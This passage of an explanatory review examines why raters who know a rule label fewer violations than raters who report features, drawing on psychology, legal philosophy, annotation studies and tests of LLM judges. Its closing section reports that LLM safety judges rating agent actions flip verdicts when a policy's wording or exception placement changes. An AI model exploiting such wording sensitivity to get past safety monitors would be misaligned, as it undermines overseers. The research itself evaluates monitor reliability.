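| Knowing the rule changes how people apply the words | Gap remains | Close to the normative labels |
| People hesitate to give the verdict | Gap remains | As harsh as the descriptive labels |

If more than one cause is at work, the results would fall between these predictions. Researchers should assign raters at random and recruit many people who each label only a few items, so that a few harsh raters cannot move the average. They could also ask some raters the same feature questions again a week later and use the share of changed answers to estimate how often raters make mistakes. That estimate could replace the assumed 5 or 10%.

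## Why would people see a feature and still deny that the rule was broken?

Balagopalan and colleagues did not test why normative raters were more lenient, and no single explanation fits all four of their settings equally well. Psychologists and legal theorists have studied several reasons why someone might see that a dog is large and still not say it breaks a rule against large dogs. The table lists four, each with a change that should make a lenient rater harsher if that explanation is right.

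| Explanation | What the rater thinks | What should make her harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs of error | It's probably large, but I'm not sure enough to accuse the owner. | Making a missed violation more costly |
| Excuse validation | The owner did nothing wrong, so I won't say he broke the rule. | A way to report the violation without blaming him |
| Purpose and moral appraisal | The rule is there to protect the neighbors, and this dog is harmless. | A dog that causes the trouble the rule was meant to prevent |
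| Coherence | This dog seems fine, so it can't be all that large. | Anything that makes her lean toward a violation early on |

### A wrongful accusation may cost more than a missed violation

Balagopalan and colleagues' benefit-of-the-doubt hypothesis concerns the consequences of mistakes. Wrongly reporting a violation may harm another person, whereas wrongly calling a dog large is only an inaccurate description. A normative rater might therefore want to be surer before reporting a violation.

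A simple model from decision theory makes this precise. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability *p* that a dog counts as large. If she says yes, she will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake is a false positive with cost C<sub>FP</sub>. If she says no, she will be wrong with probability *p*, and the mistake is a false negative with cost C<sub>FN</sub>. Saying yes has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C<sub>FP</sub> is less than *p* × C<sub>FN</sub>. Rearranged, and with ties counted as yes, this means that she should say yes when *p* is at least

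t = C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

For a dog with *p* = 0.6, the rater says that the dog is large if the two mistakes are equally bad, because *t* is then 0.5. If a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, *t* rises to 2/3 and she reports no violation, even though her view of the dog is the same.

The costs would not have to differ by much to produce the measured gaps. Suppose that, over a large set of dogs, raters' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One answer in six then falls between 1/2 and 2/3, so doubling the cost of a false positive produces a gap of about 17 points, close to the one measured for meals and pets. A gap of 8 points would require a false positive to be only about 1.4 times as costly as a false negative. (These figures are illustrations, not results from the paper.)

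Probability is relevant even when the rater can see the whole dog, because she can be unsure where "large" begins, and so whether the building's managers would count this dog as large. With a photograph of a meal, she can also be unsure of the facts, because she can't tell how much sugar the meal contains.

If this explanation is right, the gap should appear mostly in close calls, since a rater who is 95% sure would say yes at either threshold. In most of the settings, contentious items were more likely to receive significantly different labels. This is only weak support, because almost any explanation would predict the biggest differences where people are unsure. The check that replaced "violation" with "compliance" also fits this explanation, since a wrong verdict does the same harm under either wording.

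With three features, the model can also predict the opposite of leniency. A rater might think that a dog is 40% likely to be large, 40% likely to be badly groomed and 40% likely to be aggressive, with each independent of the others. She answers no to all three descriptive questions, so the dog passes. But the chance that it has at least one of the features is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That is above even the stricter threshold of 2/3, so as a normative rater she should report a violation. If raters do combine probabilities this way, dogs with several uncertain features should get harsher normative labels than descriptive ones.

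Evidence from legal decisions suggests that people can adjust how sure they need to be. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* describes an experiment with a complicated legal case in which changing the standard of proof changed how many people decided each way. But those participants had a standard to apply, while the raters in the 2023 experiment would have had to raise theirs without prompting.

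A direct test would vary the stakes. Some raters could read that a violation leads to eviction, others that it leads to a friendly reminder, and others that an aggressive dog in the building has already bitten a child. If concern about the consequences of a mistake explains the gap, the gap should be widest among raters who read about eviction, and it could disappear or reverse among those who read about the child.

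### People deny that a blameless person broke a rule

A rater may also avoid saying that a rule was broken because it sounds like blame. Turri and Blouw ran seven experiments on this in *Excuse Validation* (2015), using stories in which the facts were not in doubt.

In one story, Doreen wants to obey the speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and her speedometer shows 55. But the speedometer is faulty, and she is driving at 60. In another, Brenda enters a baking contest that allows no sweetener except natural sugar. She buys a package labeled "natural sugar", but because of a factory mix-up it contains an artificial sweetener. In a third, a chess player takes 45 seconds to move his rook. The limit is 30 seconds, but a rival has secretly changed the limit on his invitation to 60.

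In the first experiment, 153 people read one of five such stories and answered questions about the facts, such as how fast Doreen was driving and what the limit was. The researchers excluded anyone who got these wrong. Of the rest, 92% said that the character should not be criticized, and only about half agreed that there was any sense in which the character had acted incorrectly. Another 150 people answered the plainer question of whether the character broke the rules, and 56% said yes. Those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes.

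Turri and Blouw call this excuse validation, meaning that people who want to excuse someone describe what happened in a way that supports the excuse. The harm of a wrong answer can't explain it. Participants in the first experiment had just confirmed that Doreen was driving at 60 in a 55 zone, so *p* was 1, and the threshold can't rise above 1 however bad a false accusation would be. Something must therefore have put people off saying yes even though it was true.

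According to the researchers, "she broke the rules" is often an indirect way of criticizing someone. A person who thinks criticism would be unfair denies that she broke them, meaning roughly "I'm not going to blame her". If so, people should stop denying the violation once they can report it without blame. When 58 people chose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose "unintentionally broke". In another experiment, people first had the chance to mark the violation as unintentional, and 83% of them then also agreed that the character broke the rules.

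People sometimes contradicted themselves. In a story about a ship's technician who sends the wrong signal because of a misprint in his manual, 29 of 71 people said that he did not break the rules and then, on the next screen, that he unintentionally broke them. The amount of harm made no significant difference. When the wrong signal started a war, 49% said that he broke the rules, compared with 41% when someone only had to update a database by hand.

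In a later cross-cultural study, also titled *Excuse Validation*, Turri gave similar stories to 329 Korean and American adults. Overall, 47% said the character broke the rule, 69% said he unintentionally broke it, and 17% said he could be blamed. Koreans and Americans denied violations at similar rates. Older people were more likely to deny them, which could matter when recruiting raters. Turri wants this result replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

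The 31% who denied even an unintentional violation are harder to explain, since "unintentionally" removes the blame. Turri suggests that some people have absorbed the duty to punish rule-breakers so deeply that they cannot admit a blameless violation exists. A simpler possibility is that people wanted to be consistent. Everyone in this study answered the plain question first, so those who had said no would have had to contradict themselves to accept the "unintentional" description. In the two earlier experiments where people judged only that description, about 90% accepted it.

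Excuse validation is the clearest evidence that people will deny a violation they have plainly seen, but it seems to depend on a specific excuse. Turri and Blouw also tried shorter versions of the chess story. In some, the player simply went over the limit. In others, he was mistaken or had been tricked, but the story gave no details. Of 95 people, 93 said he broke the rules.

The 2023 experiment gave raters even less background about the dogs. A rater could invent an excuse, perhaps that the dog had just rolled in mud, but the results don't show that raters did this. If they were excusing blameless owners, they should have been more lenient about a dog's size, which no owner can change, than about its grooming. Researchers could also add a third answer, "violates the code through no fault of the owner", and see whether the gap shrinks. The compliance check doesn't settle the matter, because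 saying that someone's dog fails to comply is also a criticism.

### People read rules by their purpose

Someone may deny a violation because she thinks the rule was never meant for the case in front of her. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since at least 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart held that the rule's words are enough to settle clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it endangers no one in the park.

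An experiment in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* used this rule to make a comparison similar to the one between descriptive and normative questions. Participants saw pairs of possible vehicles. Depending on their group, they picked the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced which item people considered the worse violation. A rater who considers intention as well as wording could agree that a gentle Great Dane is large and still let it into the building.

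The purpose people have in mind may reflect their own idea of what is right more than what the rule's author wanted. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,473 participants in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023). In one, law students judged rules that had either a good or an evil purpose. For example, a parliament banned firearms near wild boar, either to protect an endangered population or to suppress an indigenous community's rite of passage. When the purpose was good, students rated acts that defeated it about two points higher on a seven-point scale of violation than acts that did not. When the purpose was evil, the difference was about a third of a point and not statistically significant.

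Their next experiment is closer to the puzzle about lenient raters. A city bans dogs from restaurants because unruly dogs have been bothering diners, and a blind person brings in a well-behaved guide dog. Bringing in the guide dog violates the wording of the rule but causes none of the trouble the rule was meant to prevent. Across four such stories, students' average agreement that the person had violated the rule was 2.6 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. It rose to 4.4 when the person had also done something bad that the rule did not cover, such as treating the dog cruelly.

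Flanagan and colleagues realized that these students might only have been trying not to blame the person, as Turri and Blouw had suggested, so they asked 213 other people to rate the violation and the person's moral conduct separately. When the person had broken only the words of a rule, bad conduct still raised the violation rating, from 4.1 to 4.7. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that the effect is real and not a result of having only one question to answer. But the increase was 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the earlier experiment, so indirect blame may explain part of the earlier result. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and measured violations with different questions.

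They also found that people rely more on a rule's purpose when it is easy to guess, which suggests when raters will depart from the rule's words. If a host bans shoes indoors, most people will assume that she wants to keep the floor clean, and few will guess that she wants less noise. For people who broke a rule's words but not its purpose, the average violation rating was about 2.6 on a four-point scale when the purpose was easy to guess and about 3.3 when it was obscure. The purposes of a school meal policy and a pet code are easy to guess, so raters might well have used them.

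The other finding is that hurried participants reported fewer violations when someone broke only the words of a rule. Of those who had four seconds to answer, 52% reported a violation, compared with 67% of those who had to wait at least 15 seconds, could reread the story and had to explain their answer. Crowdworkers have a reason to hurry because they are paid by the task. If haste contributed to the gap, normative raters should report more violations when they have to wait and explain their answer in a sentence.

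In the 2023 experiment, telling descriptive raters of meals and pets roughly what their answers were for did not noticeably change what they counted as large or sugary. If purpose explains the gap for meals and pets, it probably matters more when raters decide whether to make an exception than when they interpret the words. Considering a rule's purpose doesn't always make people more lenient, though, because they can also use the purpose to fault someone who obeyed the rule's words.

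### The verdict may change what people see

So far, the lenient rater has seen the same dog as everyone else and disagreed only about the verdict. Her verdict may also change how she sees the dog. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) argue that evidence shapes the conclusion people are moving toward, which in turn shapes how they judge the evidence.

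They tested this with a fictional lawsuit. A software company called Quest goes bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posts a negative message about it online, and Quest sues him for libel. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not. Before hearing about the case, students rated similar claims one at a time, each in an unrelated context. They rated the claims again after giving a verdict.

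The case was close, with 26 students deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith in the main analysis, yet three-quarters of them chose one of the top two levels of confidence on a five-point scale. Their ratings of the separate arguments had shifted to fit their verdicts. In later experiments in the series, students' memories of their original ratings shifted in the same direction. Simon et al. (2004) describe another result from this work, in which information favoring one side on a single point moved students' views on all the other points, including unrelated ones.

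Something similar could happen to a normative rater who has read the pet code. If she is inclined to let the terrier stay, its bared teeth may start to look like a grin. This would explain why normative raters reported most features less often, and it would mean they were not denying anything they saw.

Balagopalan and colleagues reject this explanation, mainly because the order of the questions made no significant difference to the verdicts. That would be good evidence if people's views of the facts shifted only after they had committed to a verdict, but in Holyoak and Simon's theory the shift helps people reach a decision. Holyoak and Simon tested this by having some students rate the arguments after reading the case but before giving a firm verdict. A rater who knows the code can likewise lean toward a verdict while she is still answering the feature questions, so the order of the questions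 might make little difference.

Their second argument, that the 2023 task was simple, is a good reason to expect a smaller effect. However, Simon et al. (2008) note that researchers have found these shifts when people apply rules to ambiguous situations, as well as when they make various factual inferences. Even a simple question like "Is this dog aggressive?" can be ambiguous.

Different people answered the descriptive and normative questions, so nobody in the experiment changed her mind about the facts. This is the remaining argument against coherence, but it doesn't count against it, because only the normative raters had a verdict that could influence their view of the dog. Any such influence would show up as a difference between the two groups.

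A better reason to doubt that coherence caused the gap is that coherence can shift judgments in either direction. Students shifted toward whichever side they favored, Quest or Smith. Coherence alone should make lenient raters more lenient and harsh raters harsher, which would not produce a gap in the same direction in all four settings. It could still enlarge a lenient tendency that had another cause, such as a wish to avoid false accusations. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a different standard of proof changed the distribution of verdicts but not the pattern of shifts. This suggests that how sure people need to be is separate from how they distort the evidence, and both could affect the same rater.

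### A school lunch has nobody to blame

Meals are a useful test of these explanations. They had the highest share of items with significantly different labels, but it is hard to say whom a lenient rater would be protecting. A meal that breaks the code is "unfit to be served in the school", and a photograph of a plate of food doesn't show who cooked it or why.

Excuse validation therefore fits meals poorly, because a meal can't have an excuse for breaking a rule, as a driver with a faulty speedometer can. Raters might imagine a well-meaning cook, but people in Turri and Blouw's experiments hardly ever denied a violation unless the story gave a specific excuse.

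Wrongly finding a violation can be worse than missing one even when nobody is blamed, because a school could throw away good food. But Balagopalan and colleagues describe the harm as harm to another person. If that mattered most, the gap should have been larger for clothing and comments than for meals, because a violation reflects directly on whoever wore the outfit or wrote the comment, but it was smaller. This is some evidence against their version of the explanation, though not strong, because the size of the gap also depends on how many items are close calls, and the meals may have included more of them.

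The explanation based on purpose seems to fit meals best. The code bars any meal with less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables, and many food photographs show a single dish. A descriptive rater who sees a plate of grilled chicken should report that the vegetables are missing. A normative rater may assume that the school would serve vegetables with it, or think that one sweet dessert does not make a lunch unhealthy. Neither thought depends on anyone being at fault. Coherence could add to the effect, since a rater who finds the lunch acceptable overall may then decide that it isn't very sugary.

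Nobody has tested whether, for meals, the rule's purpose matters more than raters' belief that a false report is worse than a missed violation. The answer would affect what developers can do with feature labels. If raters only want to be surer before they report a violation, a developer could ask descriptive raters how confident they are in each answer and count only the confident ones. The resulting labels should be close to the normative ones. That would not work if normative raters are making exceptions for decent lunches, because the feature answers don't record why a lunch deserved an exception.

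## Do other studies find a gap, and does it always run the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiment, with either crowdworkers or experts, although Balagopalan and colleagues called for tests on both.

The closest studies all differ from the 2023 design. In some, participants judge whether a platform should remove a post, not whether the post breaks a rule. In others, a story states the facts, so participants have no features to judge. The studies suggest that people are often more lenient about rules and penalties than about features, but can be harsher when a rule doesn't cover something it was meant to prevent.

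No study has used expert raters either. The closest is the first experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, in which the 127 participants were taking an introductory law course. When someone had broken the wording of a well-meant rule but not defeated its purpose, the students' average agreement that he had violated the rule was 4.55 out of 7, barely above the neutral point of 4. It was 6.25 when he had also defeated the purpose. These students had only begun their training, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge or a professional moderator would answer.

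### Hateful posts that people would not ban

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. For each tweet, participants said whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet. The rule barred users from attacking, threatening or promoting violence against people because of characteristics such as race or religion. The other participants saw no definition and went by their own opinion.

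| | No definition (31 people) | Twitter's rule shown (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet is hate speech | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| Twitter should ban it | 17.6% | 32.6% |
| Average offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.42 | 3.49 |

Without the rule, participants called tweets hate speech more than twice as often as they wanted them banned. The difference between the two rates means that in at least 22.7% of their judgments, they considered a tweet hate speech but did not want it banned.

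When participants were shown the rule, the two percentages were the same, and they answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues suggest that people adjusted their own opinions to match the definition. The rule may also have changed how participants understood the second question, from what Twitter ought to prohibit to whether it should enforce its existing ban on hateful conduct.

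The top row of the table is the closest match to the 2023 experiment, because one group judged a feature without a rule and the other judged the same tweets by a rule. The first group reported 7.7 points more hate speech. This difference is in the same direction as the descriptive-normative gap and about the size of the gap for comments, but it is weak support because it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26). Twitter's rule may also be narrower than what people ordinarily mean by hate speech. If so, the two groups were judging different features.

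Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected similar judgments on a much larger scale. They recruited 17,280 crowdworkers in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The main questions were:

- "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" (five levels, from "not at all" to "extremely")
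- "Is this a type of comment you would want to see?" (never, depends on the context, or fine)
- "Should this comment be allowed online?" (removed, depends on the context, or allowed)

Participants said they never wanted to see 37% of the comments they found at least slightly toxic. Of the comments they did not want to see, they thought 70% should not be allowed online at all. If that 70% also holds for the toxic comments alone, participants wanted to remove about a quarter of the comments they found toxic, plus any they were willing to see themselves but would keep from others. Three in ten participants never chose removal for any comment, and one in ten of those participants had rated at least one comment extremely toxic.

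Some of this difference comes from the answer options. Few forums would want to remove every comment rated "slightly toxic" or worse. Some people probably also chose "depends on the context" when they would have chosen removal on a yes-or-no question, especially since they saw each comment without the conversation around it.

This evidence is stronger than the 2023 experiment in one respect. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between groups of raters cannot explain the result. The raters' views about who should act may explain part of it. Before the rating task, 47% said the sender of a toxic comment is most responsible for addressing it, and 27% said the platform is. Someone who holds the sender responsible can find a comment very toxic and still see no reason for the platform to step in.

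### Harsh words in the question

Some of the reluctance to ban tweets may come from the word "ban". In a polling experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. The two answers amount to the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher, so fewer people agree to it.

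By the same reasoning, Ross and colleagues might have found more support for removal if they had asked whether Twitter should allow each tweet. But the wording can't explain why people who saw the rule were more willing to ban tweets, because both groups answered the same question.

In the 2023 experiment, replacing "violation" with "compliance" made no significant difference. A harsh word may matter more when people say what an authority should do than when they say whether someone followed a rule. This is a guess, since the two experiments differed in nearly every other way.

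The wording of a feature question also matters. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked crowdworkers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", with a separate group for each word. About 60% of the "toxic" group mentioned insults or demeaning remarks, compared with 55% for "hateful" and just over 40% for "offensive". Around one in ten of the "toxic" group mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, but nobody in the "hateful" group did.

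Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" for the survey because people understood it most broadly. A broad word covers more mild comments, which few people want to remove, so it probably widened the difference between finding a comment toxic and wanting it removed. If the survey had asked about hateful comments, participants would probably have flagged fewer comments and wanted to remove a larger share of those they flagged.

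When Kern and colleagues changed only the layout of their task, not its wording, the share of tweets labeled offensive moved by about 7 percentage points. Neither that experiment nor the pilot on the word "toxic" included a rule, so a difference between two sets of labels is not enough to show that people reason about rules in a special way.

### Breaking a rule and deserving a penalty

"Should the platform remove this?" is a normative question, but it differs from "Does this violate the rule?" A rater needs only the rule and the post to decide whether there is a violation. To decide whether the platform should remove the post, she may also consider free speech or whether a warning would be enough. She can say that a post breaks the rule but should stay up without contradicting herself.

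Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked about the violation and the penalty separately. They define the letter of a law as its literal meaning and its spirit as the intention that people perceive behind it. In their first experiment, 81 people imagined driving on a rural highway with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The law's stated purpose was safety, and under its wording anyone driving over 55 was breaking it. About half read that they were driving at 57, and the rest at 87.

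At 57 miles per hour, 75% said their driving was illegal, but nobody thought they should get a ticket. At 87 miles per hour, 90% said it was illegal and 88% thought they should get a ticket. If the researchers had asked only about tickets, it would have looked as if nobody thought driving at 57 broke the law.

The 25% of people driving at 57 who called their speed legal are more like the lenient raters of 2023, because they had read both the limit and their speed. But 10% of the people driving at 87 also called their speed legal. Leniency doesn't easily explain that, so some answers in both groups were probably mistakes. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

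The next experiment used a real University of Michigan parking rule, which says that a car cannot be parked "upon or across the line". Participants saw a photograph of a station wagon and imagined they had parked it. In one version, the car was over the line on the side next to a wall, where it blocked nobody. In the other, it stuck out into the neighboring space. Large majorities called both illegal (87% and 93%), but only 52% thought they should get a ticket for the car by the wall, compared with 97% for the car sticking into the neighboring space.

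In both experiments, people excused harmless violations mainly by withholding the penalty, and only a minority denied that the law was broken. Participants were judging their own imagined behavior, which might have made them more forgiving. However, in a third experiment with 122 people, those who thought someone had violated a law's intention were also more likely to want a ticket, whether they were judging themselves or a stranger.

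These results limit what the studies of hate speech and toxicity can show about the 2023 gap. Going from "this is toxic" to "remove it" requires two judgments, first that the toxic content breaks a rule and then that the violation warrants removal. In the speeding and parking stories, most of the leniency came at the second judgment, which the 2023 experiment did not include.

### When the normative question is harsher

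In another experiment by Garcia and colleagues, some answers were harsher than the rule. Sixty people read about an imaginary university where anyone whose car has a disabled license plate may park in a disabled space. The rule's stated intention was to provide accessible parking for disabled people. Half the participants imagined being disabled and parking a friend's car, which had no such plate, in one of these spaces. The other half imagined having the plate but not being disabled.

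| | Disabled driver, no plate | Driver with plate, not disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Literal result under the rule | Violation | No violation |
| Said it was illegal | 83.3% | 23.3% |
| Said it violated the law's intention | 36.7% | 80.0% |
| Said they should get a ticket | 56.7% | 33.3% |

Suppose descriptive raters had only reported whether each car had the plate, and a computer had then applied the rule. If they all read the plates correctly, the computer would find only the drivers without a plate in violation. The descriptive-normative gap would be about 17 points for the disabled driver, because some people excused the missing plate. It would be about minus 23 points for the other driver, because some people said that driver broke the rule despite having the plate.

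Only seven of the 30 people called the driver with the plate a lawbreaker, and only ten thought the driver should get a ticket. Some of the seven may have misread the story, since four of the 60 participants could not correctly say afterward whether they had been disabled in it. Unlike in the speeding story, more people gave the harsh answer to the question about the penalty than to the question about breaking the law, though the difference was only three people.

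Garcia and colleagues also looked at a real case in Georgia, where a homeowner shot and killed a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had wandered to his house. The sheriff thought the state's "stand your ground" law might cover the shooting. Among 40 people who watched a news report about it, those who thought the homeowner had violated the law's intention tended to find him more culpable, with a correlation of 0.60. This fits the idea that people can blame someone whom the letter of the law protects. But people may instead have blamed him first and inferred from this that he had violated the law's intention.

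The restaurant dog ban in Flanagan and colleagues' stories can produce both leniency and severity. Besides the blind person with a well-behaved guide dog, the stories included a performer who brings in a misbehaving pet monkey. The performer obeys the words of the ban, but the monkey can bother diners just as an unruly dog would.

A rule's wording and its purpose rarely cover exactly the same cases. A ban on dogs is broader than its purpose when it excludes a guide dog. People who consider the purpose will tend to be lenient, so normative labels will contain fewer violations than descriptive ones. The ban is narrower than its purpose when someone brings a monkey. Some people will then report a violation that no feature question about dogs could detect, so normative labels will contain more violations.

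Students agreed slightly more that there had been a violation in cases like the monkey, where someone had obeyed the words, than in cases like the guide dog, where someone had broken them. The averages were 3.1 and 2.6 out of 7, both on the "no violation" side of the scale. Online participants in the next experiment were more literal. With a different set of questions, their averages were 4.1 for breaking only the words and 3.1 for defeating only the purpose, though the latter was still higher than the 2.4 they gave to people who had done neither.

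People seem to extend a rule this way mostly when they approve of its purpose. In the first experiment, students rated someone who kept to the words of a rule but defeated its purpose. The average rating was 4.0 when the purpose was good and 2.3 when it was evil.

A rule for labeling online comments can also cover some that people don't find toxic and miss others that they do. Kumar and colleagues looked at comments that participants had not rated as toxic but that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, had. Of these, 82% were profane, like "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". A strict rule against swearing would cover that comment, although it attacks nobody. The same rule would miss another comment, which participants found toxic and Perspective scored low, suggesting that some people be locked in a room with a car's exhaust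 fumes.

This difference between broad and narrow rules may help explain why the 2023 experiment found leniency in all four settings. If many items showed a prohibited feature in a harmless form, and few were objectionable for a reason the code left out, normative raters had more chances to be lenient than harsh. With a different mix of items, the average gap could have been smaller or negative.

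The most obvious omission was in the comment guidelines, which barred threats, obscene language and negative remarks about sensitive characteristics, but not ordinary insults. "You are an absolutely disgusting hypocrite", a sample insult from Kumar and colleagues' survey, has none of the three features. Descriptive raters who answered accurately would report no violation, but a normative rater might think any decent forum would prohibit the comment and report one. Such judgments would offset some of the normative raters' leniency toward other comments, which could partly explain why the gap for comments was small. Researchers could test this by giving both groups insults that the guidelines do not mention and checking whether the normative raters report more violations.

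## Do language models that label data show the gap?

Developers now often use large language models to label data. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. It receives an item and a written question and returns a label. Unlike the small models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained, an LLM judge can read the pet code as an instruction, so whoever writes the prompt has to choose between a descriptive and a normative question.

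Nobody appears to have published a test in which language models answer both questions about the same items. Models could plausibly show the gap, since they learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about rules and excuses. They could also plausibly show no gap, since developers train them to follow written instructions closely.

The benchmark in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses "descriptive" and "normative" for a different distinction. It gave six models 697 scenarios, each with two people who had identical qualifications but differed in characteristics such as race. The models had to say which outcome was likely (the descriptive prompt) and what the outcome should be (the normative prompt). In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that a white applicant would get a job interview, citing documented discrimination, but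 picked the other applicant when asked who should get it. This contrast is closer to the one Cialdini and colleagues drew between what people do and what people approve of, and neither prompt is about a feature that would break a rule.

### A late claim and a verdict

*Time as Structure* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly, though it covers only seven legal cases. Models answered six questions about whether someone had presented a claim on time, including how many days late it was and whether it complied. GPT-5.4's answers about the dates contradicted one another four times, but its verdict never contradicted its own day count, so it never labeled a claim compliant after calculating that it was late.

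However, "days late" already assumes a deadline, so this question about a feature is not independent of the rule. A number of days also leaves much less room for interpretation than "aggressive" or "obscene".

### Rules judged alone and together

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, compared two normative questions on a larger scale. They simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's model spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave, and gave six LLM judges 500 scenarios. Depending on the condition, the judge received either a single rule, plus any others needed to interpret it, or all 57 rules.

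If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, judging one rule at a time should give the same verdict as judging the full ruleset, just as the two routes to a verdict on the terrier should agree. With all 57 rules, the two methods disagreed in 40 to 80% of scenarios, depending on the judge, and the judges were almost always more lenient when given the full ruleset. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given the full ruleset.

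Some of this disagreement could come from mistakes that add up, as with the three questions about each dog. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge considers each rule separately and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time. In a scenario that breaks no rules, the chance of at least one mistaken violation is about 2% with two rules (1 − 0.99²) and about 44% with 57 (1 − 0.99<sup>57</sup>). Disagreement would therefore grow with the number of rules even if the judge interpreted every rule the same way in both conditions.

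The results for individual rules show that this is only part of the explanation. For 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly when the other rules were present, nearly always toward leniency. Many of the largest changes were for style rules such as "Be warm", but the rate also changed for a rule about preventing imminent real-world harm.

Liao and colleagues also had the judges give a verdict on each rule before their overall verdict. The overall verdicts almost always followed from the verdicts on the rules, so the leniency arose when the judges assessed individual rules, not when they combined the results. The human gap may have a similar cause, if knowing the code changes how raters apply its words. But a model that has to assess 57 rules in one response may also assess each one less thoroughly, which is unlikely to be a problem with a three-part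 pet code.

### Models also respond to a rule's purpose

People sometimes excuse a harmless act that breaks a rule's wording. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models do the same, using stories like the one about the guide dog in a restaurant. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated whether the person in each story had broken the rule. Each model answered in 240 separate runs.

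The models might have memorized the published stories, so the researchers also wrote new ones that were not online when the models were trained. In the new restaurant story, one customer brings a well-behaved service dog and another brings a squawking parrot. In both the old and new stories, the rule's wording and its purpose each affected the ratings of people and of all four models. Both people and models gave the wording somewhat less weight in the new stories.

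Models, like people, could therefore show a gap in either direction, positive for the service dog and negative for the parrot. But the stories state the facts outright, so they can't show whether a model would describe a photograph differently after reading a rule.

The researchers also tested whether letting models reason more changed their judgments. It made no detectable difference for most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to purpose at higher reasoning settings. A developer who changes this setting may therefore also change the labels.

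### How the wording of a policy changes the verdict

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how much LLM judges' verdicts depend on the policy they are given. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and labeled each record safe or unsafe. The main experiment used four small, inexpensive models.

The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same risks. The strict one might count "any violation", for example, and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek V3.2's, and the other two models fell in between. All but one of the 398 changes across the four models were from unsafe to safe, so the models were clearly using the policy.

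The judges also responded to a change that should not have mattered. The researchers moved the policy's exceptions out of the clauses they applied to and into a section at the start, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. For three of the four judges, this changed 6 to 9% of verdicts beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was rerun. For the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the increase was only 2.7%.

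Weng and colleagues describe the judges' responses to the two changes as comparable in strength, but the lenient policy changed roughly five or more times as many verdicts for those three judges. Even so, 6 to 9% is about the size of the human gap for comments. If most of those changes went in one direction, moving an exception could produce an apparent gap even if feature questions and rule questions did not differ. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes when the exceptions moved, so this problem may mainly affect smaller models.

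The grammar of a criterion can also affect a model's verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for judging emotional support conversations. Each criterion appeared in Korean and English as a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a condition, and an exception. Six low-cost models gave different verdicts on items with the same meaning in 11 to 15% of cases.

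Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly described a counselor as ending with a summary, but then reported a violation of a Korean rule that required one. The rule contained a double negative, roughly "does not finish without summarizing", and the model had applied it backward. This looks much like the reverse of what happened in Turri and Blouw's experiments, where people knew the facts but denied a violation, perhaps to avoid blaming someone. Because the model's mistake came from misreading a sentence, a mismatch between a model's description and its verdict is not enough to show that it reasons about rules as people do.

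A model may also rely on its own idea of a word more than on the definition in the prompt. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of potentially toxic text. Narrower definitions led the models to label fewer items toxic, but improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' mistakes. If a model applies the same fixed idea of "obscene" whether it is asked if a text is obscene or if the text breaks a forum rule against obscenity, it might show a smaller gap than people do.

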